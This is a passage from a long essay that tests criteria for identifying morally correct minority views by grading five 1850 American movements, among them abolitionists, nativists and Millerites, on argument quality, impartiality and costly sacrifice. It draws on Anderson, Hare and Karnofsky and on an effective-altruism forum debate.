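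Lyman Beecher's *Six Sermons on Intemperance*, first preached in 1825, argued for temperance by describing poverty, illness and ruined families that readers could see for themselves. Beecher also reasoned from cases. He argued that people who were horrified by the slave trade because it tore husbands from wives should look at what spirits did to families at home. He wanted public opinion to drive spirits out of lawful commerce, as it had already driven slavery out of half the country. This is a good argument for giving up spirits, but it does not justify the legal ban on all alcohol that many crusaders wanted by 1850. Critics could also point out that Jesus made wine at Cana. Like the abolitionists, the crusaders had to appeal to the Bible's general message against passages that seemed to permit the practice.

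Samuel Morse's *Foreign Conspiracy Against the Liberties of the United States* (1835) starts from the fact that a society in Vienna was sending money to Catholic missions in America. Morse inferred that the Austrian government was using the missions to undermine the republic, and that Catholic immigrants would vote as their priests instructed. The inference is weak, because American Protestants were also paying for missions abroad, and few of them would have called those missions a plot by the American government. Nativists also argued that consistency required immigrants to wait twenty-one years to vote, since native-born Americans had to live in the country for that long first. But native-born Americans had to wait because they were children, which was no reason to make adult immigrants wait.

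William Miller would have done surprisingly well on this criterion. In his lectures, published as a book in 1836, he started from the Book of Daniel, which says that "the sanctuary" will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read each day as a year, as many Protestant scholars did, counted from a Persian decree of 457 BC and arrived at 1843. When critics quoted the verse saying that nobody knows the day or the hour, he replied that he had named only a year.

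The weakness of Miller's argument is that it has so many steps. The prophecy had to concern the end of the world, its days had to mean years, the count had to begin in 457 BC and the cleansing had to mean Christ's return. If a friendly reader in 1840 thought each of these 80% likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all four were right would be only 41%. By the cut-off, this estimate was unnecessary because the conclusion had turned out false, so at least one premise had to be false too.

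The secessionist case was more respectable than its purpose. Secessionists argued that the states had ratified the Constitution separately, as sovereign parties to an agreement, and that each party could judge for itself whether the others had broken the agreement and then leave. Senator Daniel Webster of Massachusetts had argued in 1830 that the American people as a whole had made the Constitution, but the secessionists could reply that the people had voted state by state. They could also quote the Declaration of Independence, which bases government on the consent of the governed. Garrison's followers were in a weak position to object, since they wanted the free states to leave the Union.

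The fire-eaters did worst on consistency. Slaves made up well over half the population of South Carolina, and nobody had asked for their consent. Defenders of state sovereignty should have opposed the Fugitive Slave Act that Congress passed in September 1850, because it overrode Northern state laws protecting people accused of being runaways, but Southern politicians had demanded it.

| Minority | Does the conclusion follow? | Do opponents accept the premises? | Are there good answers to objections? | Does it fit settled judgments? |
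|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Yes | Equality in general, but often not for black people | On compensation, yes; on Leviticus, no | Well on theft and the slave trade; badly on violence |
| Temperance crusaders | For giving up spirits, yes; for a ban on all alcohol, no | Mostly | Partly | Well, apart from wine in the Bible |
| Nativists | No | The money from Vienna, but not the plot | Few | Badly, given religious liberty |
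| Millerites | Yes | Many Protestants accepted most of them | Yes, until the date passed | Fairly well |
| Fire-eaters | For a right to secede, yes | Separate ratification, but not a right to leave | Partly | Badly, given the Fugitive Slave Act |

Someone grading the arguments at the end of 1850 could have dismissed those of the nativists and of the Millerites, whose predicted date for Christ's return had already passed. The temperance crusaders' argument that drink does harm would have passed, but their argument for a ban would have failed or nearly failed. The fire-eaters' argument for a right to secede would have received a middling mark. The abolitionists would probably have come first, but by a smaller margin than most modern readers would expect, and a grader who rejected their premise about black equality would have put them much lower.

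### What abolitionists and slaveholders both believed

Anderson doubts that the usual methods of moral philosophy would have picked out the abolitionists. In *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015), she examines how white abolitionists argued with defenders of slavery, and finds that their arguments did little to correct the other side's bias. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule and the equality of human beings before God, but they disagreed about what these principles required in a country with slavery, and the principles could not settle that disagreement.

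Asking people to imagine changing places did not help much either. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister and president of Brown University, asked whether a master would be willing for someone else to enslave him on the same grounds. One Southern writer readily answered no, arguing that Southern masters were competent to govern themselves and that nobody should enslave a people fit for freedom. The answer is consistent, but it assumes what the two sides were disputing.

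Anderson's finding about reflective equilibrium is the most damaging for this criterion. This method, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, involves going back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, adjusting either until they fit together. In her view, it did not clearly favour the abolitionists, because white abolitionists shared many authoritarian, biblical and racist premises with their opponents.

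Suppose that a white American in 1850 believes that the Bible is a reliable moral guide and permits servitude, that some people rightly live under the authority of others, as wives and children did, that black people are less capable than white people, and that all men are created equal. These beliefs are in tension. The easiest way to reconcile them is to drop or narrow the belief about equality, as Calhoun did. To become an abolitionist, this person would have to reinterpret Leviticus, explain why a husband's authority differs from a master's, and give up the belief in black inferiority. If the best way to reconcile beliefs is the one that changes the fewest, this person should accept slavery.

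Consistency reasoning shares this weakness, since it can reveal a conflict between two judgments without showing which one to give up. For decades, abolitionists had pointed out the conflict between allowing slavery and banning the slave trade. A few years after the cut-off, some fire-eaters noticed the same conflict and concluded that Congress should reopen the trade.

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson gives a more general reason for distrusting armchair argument. People who consult their moral intuitions about an imagined case are rehearsing a decision and their reaction to its results. People often regret real decisions even after thinking hard about them, so she expects a rehearsal to be even less reliable. She compares moral inquiry to medicine, where researchers use blind trials because they know wishful thinking affects them. Her main remedy is for the people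 a practice harms to join the argument and resist the practice.

Anderson seems right that reflective equilibrium could have led to either conclusion about slavery. But some of the shared premises were false factual claims, such as that black people could not manage their own lives or that slaves were contented. People with no settled view on slavery could have checked these claims in 1850. If a grader had marked those premises by the evidence for them, rather than by how many people believed them, it would have been much harder for the slaveholder to make his beliefs consistent while still defending slavery.

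### A slaveholder who lost the argument

At least one slaveholder changed his mind after trying to answer a case against slavery. Furman University's *Furman's Legacy of Slavery* describes William Henry Brisbane, who came from a slaveholding family in Beaufort District, South Carolina. In 1835, as editor of a Baptist newspaper, he attacked opponents of slavery in the churches. He then tried and failed to refute Wayland, whose textbook *The Elements of Moral Science* appeared that year. As he studied the Bible further, he found slavery harder to reconcile with it.

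Civil War Baptists' *Baptists and the American Civil War* adds that Brisbane had owned more than thirty people and that family and friends scorned him. He moved to Cincinnati in 1838 and explained his change of mind in a speech there in 1840. Accounts differ on when he freed his slaves. *Baptists and the American Civil War* describes a gradual process that began in South Carolina, while the Wisconsin Historical Society's *A former slaveholder explains how he became an abolitionist, 1840* mentions it after his move north.

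Brisbane is a better judge of Wayland's argument than a sympathetic reader in Boston would have been, because he had the training to find a flaw in it and stood to lose a great deal of property if he didn't. His failure to find one is therefore some evidence that the argument had no obvious flaw, at least for someone who accepted the authority of the Bible. This supports the claim that slavery is wrong, but not the whole abolitionist programme, since Wayland did not call for immediate abolition. In 1838 he published a book arguing that Northerners had no duty to interfere with slavery in the Southern states.

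One convert does not show how the argument affected slaveholders in general. Other Southerners read Wayland and wrote rebuttals. Richard Fuller, a Baptist minister in Brisbane's district, debated Wayland in letters that they published in 1845, and neither conceded the main question. Some slaveholders turned against slavery for reasons that had little to do with books. Christianity Today quotes a letter in which William Turpin, a South Carolina merchant, described freeing about fifty people. He mentioned his half-century in a slave state and his knowledge of how owners treated their slaves.

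An argument can persuade an intelligent and serious person and still be wrong. Miller's calculation, for example, persuaded William Watkins, who had earlier helped to change Garrison's mind about colonization.

Some critics of Anderson reply that reasoning favours the truth on balance, even if it often fails in a particular debate. Both sides can use violence or money equally well, but a careful argument is easier to make for a true view. People who defend a false view have to keep adding claims to protect it, and each added claim may also be wrong. For example, Southern writers who narrowed "all men" to white men had to explain the laws against teaching slaves to read, and those who called slavery a kind of guardianship had to explain why slaves were sold at auction.

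The reply is plausible, but it describes a tendency over a long period, and a designer has to choose at one moment. Anderson mentions "endless volumes" in which slaveholders argued that their slaves lived better than Northern workers. Educated people with leisure and a strong motive can keep adding claims for generations. By 1850 defenders of slavery had been doing so for decades, and a grader at the time would have had to notice that their case was becoming more complicated as well as longer.

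Critics also complain that Anderson draws a general lesson from one country. Anderson (2014) partly answers this in *The Quest for Free Labor*, which compares what happened after emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. She concludes that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. But all of these cases concern slavery, so they cannot show how well argument works on other questions.

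### Persuading people and being right

These disputes conflate whether moral arguments change many people's minds with whether groups with better arguments are more often right. The criterion needs to treat these as separate questions.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, address the question about changing minds, mainly by criticizing the theory of the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell. Kumar and Campbell hold that consistency reasoning has caused much of the moral progress of recent centuries, including the end of slavery. In their theory, people first learn new facts about a group, such as what its members can do or how much they suffer. They then notice that they have been treating like cases differently, and many correct the mistake.

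The experimental evidence for this is thin. Kumar and Campbell rely on studies of "trolley" dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by killing one. In one version the rescuer pushes a man to his death, and in another pulls a switch that diverts a trolley onto him. People who read the pushing case first judge pulling the switch more harshly. Kumar and May, who defend the power of moral reasoning, think these people are probably making their two answers consistent.

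Rehren and Blunden reply that other psychologists have explained the effect differently, and that it is small. In one of the studies it moved the average answer by half a point on a seven-point scale. Someone who goes from defending slavery to condemning it has to move much further. Many small shifts might add up, but Rehren and Blunden know of no research that follows people over time to see whether such changes last.

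Rehren and Blunden find the historical evidence no better. Even if more Northerners in the 1840s had access to accounts of life under slavery, and more Northerners opposed it, the people who read the accounts may not have been the ones who changed their minds. Opponents of slavery may have bought the accounts because they already agreed with them, or religious revivals may have encouraged both the reading and the opposition. And if the accounts did convert their readers, they could have done so through pity or shame instead of reasoning. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody knows whether argument had an effect, and they leave open the possibility that it persuaded a few people whose views then spread by other means.

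Kumar and May are more hopeful because they think of reasoning as slow and social. They cite an experiment in which students who studied an argument against factory farming bought slightly fewer meals with meat over the following weeks than students who studied one about charity. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown similarly thinks new ways of thinking about morality had a notable effect in the eighteenth century, but that they deepened a dislike of slavery people already felt.

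A designer can use the criterion without settling this dispute, because the graders only have to read the arguments, whether or not the public ever did. An argument can be more or less popular than its quality warrants. Tam thinks it arguable that the British widely understood slavery to be wrong long before the campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, and that they went along with the trade because their shared idea of national honour supported it. If so, the abolitionists there had already won the argument, but the trade had continued. Miller's argument, by contrast, won tens of thousands of followers in a few years.

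The criterion depends on whether the side with better arguments is more often right, and there is much less evidence on that. A proper test would need many old disputes, graders who did not know the outcomes, and a count of how often the higher-marked side was right. The five groups are too few for that, and their results are mixed. Both the nativists and Miller were wrong, although Miller argued well and the nativists did not.

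Kumar and Campbell expect consistency reasoning to improve people's morals only when those people have accurate beliefs about the world. So the graders should also check the factual premises separately, and should not give a high mark to an argument that is consistent only because its author is misinformed.

### Who does the grading

Two honest people in 1850 could have followed the same procedure and reached opposite results. Suppose a reader in Ohio gives each of the four premises in the argument for emancipation a 95% chance of being true and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is then about 81%. A reader in Virginia agrees about three of them but gives only a 20% chance to the premise that slaves are men in the Declaration's sense, which lowers the result to about 17%. Both would say that the argument is valid and that they had graded it fairly.

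Asking for premises that opponents already accept makes this worse, because it lets the opponents decide what needs proof. *Deliberation and Emancipation* (Yaure, 2018) finds this complaint in the political writings of Douglass and his fellow black abolitionist Martin Delany. People who wanted to preserve slavery could treat it as an "open question" whether black people belonged to the moral community, and then use their power to control the answer. Black speakers who joined the debate were also at a disadvantage, because taking them seriously seemed to assume the point in dispute. In a speech of July 1852, Douglass refused to argue that slavery was wrong, saying his audience already knew it.

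Douglass gave that speech after the cut-off, but graders in 1850 could have seen the problem he described. If they decide that the humanity of slaves needs no proof, they have settled most of the dispute before reading any texts, and a fire-eater would have reason to call the procedure rigged. If they demand proof, they give slaveholders a veto over the strongest argument against slavery.

People in 1850 also disagreed about who was qualified to judge. Baxter wrote that people at a distance could not understand slavery. *Slavery Consistent with Christianity*, a proslavery lecture of 1840, made the same complaint and added that abolitionists lacked the affectionate ties with slaveholders that would have helped them judge calmly. By that standard, slaveholders' friends would have been the best graders. Choosing people without prejudice would not have settled the matter either. The historian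 Nathan Alexander writes in *The Curse of Race Prejudice* that Americans used the charge of prejudice both to attack racial inequality and to maintain it.

The difficulty extends to the settled judgments that graders use to check an argument. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), Anderson asks how people today can know that the rejection of slavery was moral learning without simply assuming that their current beliefs are right. Graders in 1850 would have had the same trouble with their own beliefs. If a designer had chosen graders to represent the voters of the time, nearly all would have been white men, and many would have thought it settled that black people were inferior.

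A mixed panel would have been better. It could have included slaveholders, Northern merchants and free black readers such as Douglass, and published each grader's marks separately instead of averaging them. A wide spread of marks on one premise would at least have shown a designer where the graders disagreed. The panel could also have given more credit for points that an argument's opponents conceded. Baxter accepted that slaveholding had to stop at once if it was wrong in itself, and Calhoun accepted that slavery contradicted the Declaration's words about equality, though neither man wanted to help the abolitionists. Given these concessions, the panel could have focused on whether Calhoun was right to give up equality and whether the claims about black inferiority were true.

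## Impartiality and freedom from self-interest

Graders who cannot agree on whose premises are true may still agree that a moral claim deserves less trust when it suits the people making it. White Southerners had used this standard for decades, complaining that Northern manufacturers who called a tariff good for the country really meant that it was good for manufacturers. A slaveholder therefore had a reason to accept impartiality as a criterion before he saw how it applied to slavery.

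### Three tests of impartiality

A group can be impartial in one way but not in another, so a grader needs a separate test for each kind of impartiality. Its members may be willing to live under the rule they propose, may have nothing to gain from it, or may give everyone's interests the same weight.

In the role-reversal test, the grader checks whether a group's supporters would still accept its demand if they were the ones it burdened. The grader writes the demand as a rule without proper names, lists the people who would lose by it, and looks for evidence from before the cut-off that supporters would accept the rule in those people's place. A group passes if some supporters already bear the burden or have convincingly said they would. It fails if they refuse or make an exception for themselves.

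The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave this test its best-known modern form in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains his example of three people, A, B and C. A owes money to B, who wants to have him jailed for it, but B also owes money to C. B can consistently say "I will put A into prison", but if he says that he ought to, he commits himself to a principle about creditors in general, and by that principle C should jail him. Hare thought the argument worked even if B had no debts, because B would still have to accept being jailed in an imagined case where he was in debt.

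The basic idea was familiar long before the cut-off. In *Thoughts on the Necessity of Improving the Condition of the Slaves* (1823), Thomas Clarkson, a British campaigner against the slave trade, asked readers to weigh the slave's claim to liberty against the owner's claim to property. He was sure that a man who had to choose between his liberty and his gold would choose liberty at once.

For the self-interest test, the grader estimates whether typical supporters would gain money, office or status if they got their way. A group passes if they would gain little. (What supporters actually gave up for the cause is separate evidence.)

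For the equal-weight test, the grader lists everyone whose life the demand would change and checks whether the group's leading text accounts for what each person would gain or lose. Losses of the same size must count equally, whoever bears them. The score can be the share of affected people whose interests the text treats this way. For example, a pro-slavery secessionist's pamphlet that ignored the slaves of South Carolina would have left out nearly 58% of the state's population.

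### Results for the five groups

Abolitionists do well on role reversal because several of them had been slaveholders, the people who stood to lose from immediate emancipation. James Birney, the Liberty Party's presidential candidate in 1840 and 1844, had freed his own slaves, as had Brisbane.

How abolitionists score on self-interest depends on which ones the grader has in mind. White abolitionists in Boston, such as William Lloyd Garrison, had little to gain, but Frederick Douglass was legally a slave until British friends bought his freedom in 1846, and people still in slavery had more to gain from abolition than anyone. A grader who marks people down for self-interest would therefore trust Garrison more than Douglass on slavery.

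It seems better to treat a personal stake as a reason to check someone's factual claims against other sources, whichever side they are on. Penalising only gains that come at somebody else's expense is another option, but slaveholders would have said that emancipation came at their expense. At an average price of nearly $400, the 3.2 million enslaved people were worth about $1.2 billion to their owners, and the immediatists proposed no compensation. A grader who dismisses that loss already believes that the owners had no right to the property.

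The fire-eaters fail more clearly. Rhett and Ruffin owned plantations and slaves, and secession was meant to protect both. They also fail on role reversal, because they would hardly have accepted being enslaved themselves. In their speeches, they called government by a Northern majority slavery and said that no free people should submit to it, even though that majority could not sell their children, as a slaveholder could sell a slave's.

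Nativists could state their case as universal rules. "Nobody should vote until they have lived in a country for twenty-one years" doesn't mention any religion or nation, and James Harper could have said sincerely that he would wait that long to vote if he moved to France. Even the claim about Catholics can be worded generally, as a rule that nobody should hold office if the head of their church is also a foreign ruler. The Pope then governed a state in central Italy, so the rule would cover Catholics without naming them.

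Hare's theory does not forbid tailored rules. *Hare's Error* quotes his point that a rule can be universal and still very specific, as long as it applies to everyone who fits the description. A grader can catch some tailored rules by looking for other people who fit them. For example, nativists seldom warned that English Anglicans were agents of Queen Victoria, though she was the supreme governor of their church. The nativists also fail on self-interest, because many were native-born craftsmen who competed with immigrants for work, or politicians who expected most immigrants to vote for their opponents.

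Temperance crusaders had already given up drink, and a ban would have applied to them too. Some were former drunkards who said they wished someone had stopped them earlier. A few employers wanted sober workers and many wives wanted sober husbands, but most crusaders had no obvious self-interest in a ban. But they gave little weight to the pleasure of moderate drinkers.

The Millerites may have the best record on impartiality and freedom from self-interest. They expected the same judgment for everyone, warned rich and poor, black and white, and demanded repentance of themselves first. Critics accused Himes, the Millerite publisher, of making money from his newspapers, but a profit motive could not explain why tens of thousands of people believed him.

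| Minority | Role reversal | Self-interest | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolitionists | Pass | Pass for most white members; black members had much to gain | Pass, if owners' financial losses do not count |
| Temperance crusaders | Pass | Mostly pass | Mostly pass |
| Nativists | Pass, if they word the rule carefully | Fail | Fail |
| Millerites | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fire-eaters | Fail | Fail | Fail, unless slavery benefited slaves |

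These tests would have helped a designer in 1850 by excluding the fire-eaters, the group it would have been most harmful to promote. But the tests would have given the Millerites at least as much weight as the abolitionists. The Millerites could easily be impartial because their main claim was a prediction, and a false prediction can threaten everybody equally.

### Hare's fanatic

The fire-eaters fail the role-reversal test because they wanted an exception for themselves. Hare also considered people who want no exception. In *Toleration and Fanaticism* (1963), he distinguished interests (what a person wants, or needs in order to get what they want) from ideals (views about what is supremely good). A fanatic, in Hare's sense, will sacrifice other people's interests and his own for an ideal.

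In *Fanaticism*, Cassam (2021) retells Hare's imagined conversation between a liberal and a Nazi. The liberal asks whether the Nazi would still want all Jews killed if he found out that he was a Jew himself. A bully would back down, but the fanatic replies that in that case he would deserve to die, and so he passes the role-reversal test.

In *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977), Norton explains why the test fails here. Someone who wants his money back must turn that private wish into a general rule before he can call it a duty, and many private wishes fail at that step. An ideal is already a general rule, so the step rules out no ideals. To deal with the fanatic, Hare had to rely on what he called "fortunate contingent facts", mainly that fanatics are rare.

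Hare later tried to close the gap by arguing that anyone who fully imagines being in another person's position must take on that person's wishes about it. Chappell (2008), in *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism*, replies that this confuses two thoughts. Applied to slavery, the thoughts are "If I were a slave, I would want to be free" and "I want people to free me if I am ever a slave." A slaveholder can accept the first and deny the second. He might say that as a slave he would foolishly long for freedom, and that a good master should ignore this.

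Chappell adds that nearly everyone reasons like this about something. When he imagines himself with racist preferences, he does not want anyone to satisfy them, and he hopes that people would change his mind. An abolitionist had to say something similar: "If I were a slaveholder, I would want to keep my slaves, and nobody should let me." A grader who excluded everyone who answered this way would exclude the abolitionists along with the fanatic.

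Dom, a commenter on Chappell's post, distinguished between people who never consider the other person's point of view, people who have false beliefs about it, and people who understand it and disregard it. Only the last group are fanatics in Hare's sense. Slaveholders who said that their slaves were contented had, at best, false beliefs, and the remedy for those is evidence. Anderson found that asking defenders of slavery to imagine themselves in the slaves' place did little to move them, which fits the view that many of them disagreed with abolitionists about the facts of the slaves' situation.

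Hare finally treated an ideal as one more preference and added up everybody's preferences by strength. The fanatic then loses because his victims care more, or because there are more of them. But the result now depends on how many people are on each side. About 20 million Americans were not enslaved in 1850. If all of them had mildly preferred to keep slavery, the preferences of the 3.2 million enslaved people would have had to be more than six times as strong to outweigh theirs. They surely were, but the grader would have had to measure this, and a larger majority would have made the task harder. Dom raised the same worry about a small ethnic group in a large racist community. A designer who wants to correct the majority should be wary of a test in which the majority's size counts in its favour.

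Cassam would exclude the fanatic by judging his ideals. He says a full-blown fanatic has "perverted" ideals, meaning morally objectionable ones, and an unwarranted contempt for the interests of others. Garrison was willing to override the interests of slaveholders, but nobody had a duty to respect those interests, and he was appealing to an ideal of liberty that Americans already professed. Cassam therefore calls him a radical rather than a fanatic. Some abolitionists did call themselves fanatics, including Wendell Phillips of Boston, according to the political scientist Joel Olson.

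This is a sensible verdict on Garrison, but no grader could have reached it in 1850 without first deciding that slavery was wrong. Hare later dropped the idea that fanatics must have bad ideals, and Cassam quotes him as saying that "one may be fanatical about moral opinions even when they are sound ones".

Hare's account of the liberal is more useful, especially for temperance. His liberal may promote an ideal but may not force it on others by law, except where their conduct interferes with someone else's interests. Asking people to sign a temperance pledge is clearly allowed. Whether a ban is allowed depends on how much of the harm from drink falls on wives and children, and how much of that harm a narrower law could prevent. Abolition easily meets the liberal's standard, as long as the interests of enslaved people count.

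### Who counts

Americans were arguing about that condition. The equal-weight test starts with a list of everyone affected, and two graders can follow it honestly with different lists. One lists 3.2 million enslaved people as equals and finds in favor of the abolitionists. The other lists them as dependants whose wishes matter less, or leaves them out as property, and finds that emancipation would ruin the South and benefit nobody. Telling both graders to "count everyone equally" does not resolve the disagreement, because each thinks they are already doing so.

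Designers could specify in advance that every human being counts equally. This is a good rule, but a designer who adopts it because it gives the right answer about slavery has built that answer into the test. Yudkowsky's chronophone thought experiment illustrates this error. The neutral observer of 1850 would need some other reason to accept the rule.

One reason is that the excuses for exclusion were mostly factual claims, and people had already tested some of them. The 1840 census seemed to show that insanity was about ten times as common among free black Northerners as among slaves. As secretary of state in 1844, Calhoun cited the figures to the British government as evidence that freedom harmed black people. By then Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, had found that the census listed insane black residents in towns where no black people lived. In Worcester, it had counted 133 white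 patients at the state hospital as black. The American Statistical Association asked Congress to correct the figures. James McCune Smith, a black New York physician with a medical degree from Glasgow, also published a refutation, and his own career was evidence against claims of natural incapacity.

The evidence from anatomy was more mixed. Friedrich Tiedemann, a German anatomist, filled skulls with millet seed to measure their capacity, and told the Royal Society in London in 1836 that he had found no important difference between Africans and Europeans. Samuel Morton of Philadelphia reported in 1839 that African skulls were smaller on average. In March 1850 the Harvard naturalist Louis Agassiz told a scientific meeting in Charleston that the human races had separate origins. A grader who deferred to eminent scientists could have ended up on either side. A 2025 blog review of Eric Herschthal's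 *The Science of Abolition* notes that people bent science to fit what they already believed, even though it appeared objective.

Checking individual claims was safer than comparing reputations. Nobody needed a theory of race to see that the census was wrong when it counted insane black residents in a town with no black residents. The false census figures and the achievements of people like Smith and Douglass refuted the claim that black people could not manage freedom. They did not prove that all groups had the same average ability, so a stubborn opponent could still argue that the averages differed.

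Average ability was irrelevant to whether slavery was justified. Thomas Jefferson, a slaveholder who had suggested in print that black people were less intelligent, wrote in 1809 that whatever their talent, "it is no measure of their rights". He added that superior understanding had not made Isaac Newton the owner of anyone else. A grader could have used this argument while still doubting that black and white people were equally talented. White Americans did not enslave the least able white people, so they could not consistently use low ability as a reason to enslave anyone.

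The evidence therefore removes much, but not all, of the circularity. Someone who openly held that colour alone determined whose interests counted had made no factual mistake that Jarvis or Smith could correct. Most defenders of slavery instead said that it was good for the slaves. In doing so, they admitted that the slaves' interests mattered and made a claim that could be tested by asking the slaves.

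### Future-proof ethics as a criterion

In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky tries to answer who counts with a general principle, sentientism, which holds that anyone capable of pleasure and suffering counts, whether a person, a farm animal or perhaps a computer program. Sentientism also meets the cut-off, because Bentham argued in 1789 that what matters about an animal is its capacity to suffer, whether or not it can reason or speak. An overseer who threatened to whip a slave was relying on the slave's capacity to suffer, so slaveholders could hardly deny it. A slaveholder could object that he relied on the same capacity in his oxen, but Bentham would have agreed and counted the oxen too.

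Karnofsky combines sentientism with two other principles. One is systemization, which means deriving moral judgments from a few principles that have survived a lot of scrutiny instead of judging each case by intuition. He distrusts case-by-case intuitions because people tend to believe what is convenient for them or normal in their community, mistake disgust at unfamiliar people for moral insight, and misjudge complicated policies. Most of these warnings apply to a white Southerner's feeling that slavery was acceptable, but few apply to an abolitionist in a town where mobs attacked abolitionists.

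Thin utilitarianism is the view that any two benefits or harms can be compared on one consistent scale, so enough small benefits can outweigh a large harm. Karnofsky bases it on work by the economist John Harsanyi, which he thinks shows that people who want their ethics to rest on the needs and wants of others are pushed towards some form of utilitarianism. He leaves out other ideas that often go with utilitarianism, such as the belief that the end justifies the means, and he has separate personal rules against lying and breaking promises.

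Under this principle, a thin utilitarian has to add up the gains and losses from slavery before judging it. Suppose that 100 million people bought slightly cheaper clothes because slaves picked the cotton. Each buyer would have to gain only about a thirtieth of what each enslaved person lost for the total gain to exceed the total loss. The real gain was surely far smaller, if there was any.

Hare accepted this consequence. *Slaves and Citizens* describes his imaginary land of Juba, where a kindly elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good and poor free people from a neighbouring island try to become slaves. Hare thought it would be right not to abolish slavery there, but that real masters would almost never behave so well. *Slavery and Utilitarianism* reports that he condemned actual slavery because it causes misery and treats equal interests unequally. But the fire-eaters claimed that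 South Carolina was already much like Juba, so thin utilitarianism gives the right answer in 1850 only to a grader who knows that their claim was false.

Karnofsky thinks Bentham's record of being ahead of his time is at least a reason to put serious weight on the moral judgments of people drawn to utilitarianism and sentientism. We can test this proposal by asking whose judgments it would have favored in 1850.

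Bentham opposed slavery but wanted emancipation to be gradual, a less bold position than his reputation suggests. In *Principles of the Civil Code*, he observed that slavery varied greatly in severity from one society to another. *Did he though?* quotes a book review describing the complaint that he balanced the security of slaveholders' property against equality. The scholar Fred Rosen replies there that Bentham's position was more sophisticated and more plausible than his critics allow. Either way, a grader who followed Bentham would have given extra weight to opponents of slavery, but not to those who wanted immediate emancipation.

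America had few avowed utilitarians, and they disagreed about slavery. Richard Hildreth, who translated Bentham's work on legislation, wrote an antislavery novel and a book attacking the South as a despotism. Thomas Cooper, who also judged laws by their usefulness, wrote against the slave trade in England in 1787. He later became a slaveholder and president of South Carolina College, defended slavery, and said in an 1827 speech that Southerners would soon have to calculate the value of the Union. A designer who gave extra weight to utilitarians would therefore have promoted both an ally of the abolitionists and a teacher of the South's radical secessionists.

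Karnofsky endorses his system with reservations and says he tends to compromise between it and common-sense ethics. For someone in 1850, the common-sense side of that compromise would have tolerated slavery.

### Would impartial reformers have joined the abolitionists?

On 24 December 2025 Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, started an argument about this on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out impartially how to do the most good with limited money and time. In *EAs would mostly not have been abolitionists*, Elmore (2025) imagined a forum user of 1858 who will not oppose his slaveholding uncle, wants a job running a plantation, and complains that abolitionists are extreme and make him feel bad. She meant this as a criticism of people who try to make AI safer by working with the companies that build it.

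The post was unpopular, scoring −23, and some of the disagreement was about what "abolitionist" means. Eric Neyman took it to mean someone who would vote to end slavery. He thought nearly all effective altruists would have qualified, just as most of them oppose factory farming even though many still eat meat. Ben West pointed out that more than half the members of the New York Manumission Society, founded in 1785, owned slaves. A committee proposed a timetable for members to free their slaves, but the plan failed. Elmore replied that freeing slaves is different from abolishing slavery, and West agreed that her imaginary user was not much like a radical abolitionist.

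The Manumission Society gives some support to both sides. It campaigned for gradual emancipation, which New York adopted in 1799. But the 1799 law freed only children born after 4 July of that year, and only after they had served into their twenties. People who were already enslaved had to wait until 1827, when a separate law passed in 1817 ended slavery in the state. Immediatists later rejected delays of this kind. If a designer had consulted impartial reformers in 1850, they would probably have said that slavery was wrong, but many would have answered as Bentham and Condorcet did on whether it should end at once.

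In another thread, *If EAs existed 100 years ago would they support Prohibition*, one commenter raised a more specific version of Elmore's worry, that effective altruists would have dismissed abolition as hopeless and looked for ways to improve the welfare of slaves on plantations. The commenter also quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper, who hoped that a similar group in the 1840s would at least not have expelled a member for saying that black people were exactly as valuable as white people.

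The same commenters were much less sure that impartial reformers would have resisted Prohibition. One thought it had not been so bad, and another had come to doubt that it failed, because domestic violence seemed to have fallen by more than bootlegging violence rose. Several preferred taxes on alcohol, but one of them doubted that half measures such as taxes could have won the argument before anyone had seen a national ban go wrong. If so, impartial reformers in 1850 might well have supported the temperance crusaders' ban while asking the abolitionists to be patient.

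## Sacrifice, sincerity and confidence

Advising patience carries little risk for a reformer, but openly opposing slavery could be very dangerous, as it was for Elijah Lovejoy. Mobs had already destroyed three of his printing presses when another attacked the warehouse in Alton, Illinois, where he was guarding the fourth, in November 1837. HistoryNet describes a crowd dragging him from his press, but most accounts say he went outside to stop the attackers from burning the roof and one of them shot him.

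A designer might give extra weight to groups whose members have knowingly accepted serious losses for their cause. Slaveholders had a reason to accept this criterion before knowing which groups it would favour, because they too admired the signers of the Declaration of Independence for pledging their lives and fortunes.

### Why costly acts are evidence of belief

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. Every applicant claims to be hard-working, and the employer cannot check. Finishing a difficult degree while holding a full-time job is better evidence than the claim, because a lazy applicant would find it much harder. In general, an act separates believers from pretenders if only believers would find it worth the sacrifice.

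Suppose that a sincere abolitionist would spend up to $500 on the cause, while a man who merely enjoys the company of reformers would spend up to $20. Both will pay $2 for an antislavery newspaper, so subscribing is little evidence of sincerity. Only the abolitionist will pay $300 to replace a press that a mob has smashed.

An act can be evidence of sincerity even if the believer doesn't see it as a sacrifice. A farmer who is certain that the world will end on 22 October expects to lose nothing by leaving his potatoes in the ground, but a pretender would expect to lose a winter's income. Leaving the crop unharvested is therefore excellent evidence that the farmer believes, although it does not show that he is generous.

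Sacrifices can also bring rewards. If a congregation trusts and helps its most generous members, an unbeliever may give money to get that help. A grader therefore has to subtract from a sacrifice whatever it earned in votes, sales or reputation.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich looked at the same acts from the observer's side. People learn much of what they believe from others, who may be lying. Henrich argues that listeners protect themselves by paying more attention to claims when the speaker acts in ways that would make little sense without real belief. He calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays. *Credibility Enhancing Displays, religious scandal and the decline of Irish Catholic orthodoxy* gives the example that people are more likely to install solar panels if those who recommend them have panels on their own roofs. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* cites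 a cross-cultural study in which parents' displays, such as attending services or keeping a religious diet, predicted a person's supernatural belief better than the person's thinking style did.

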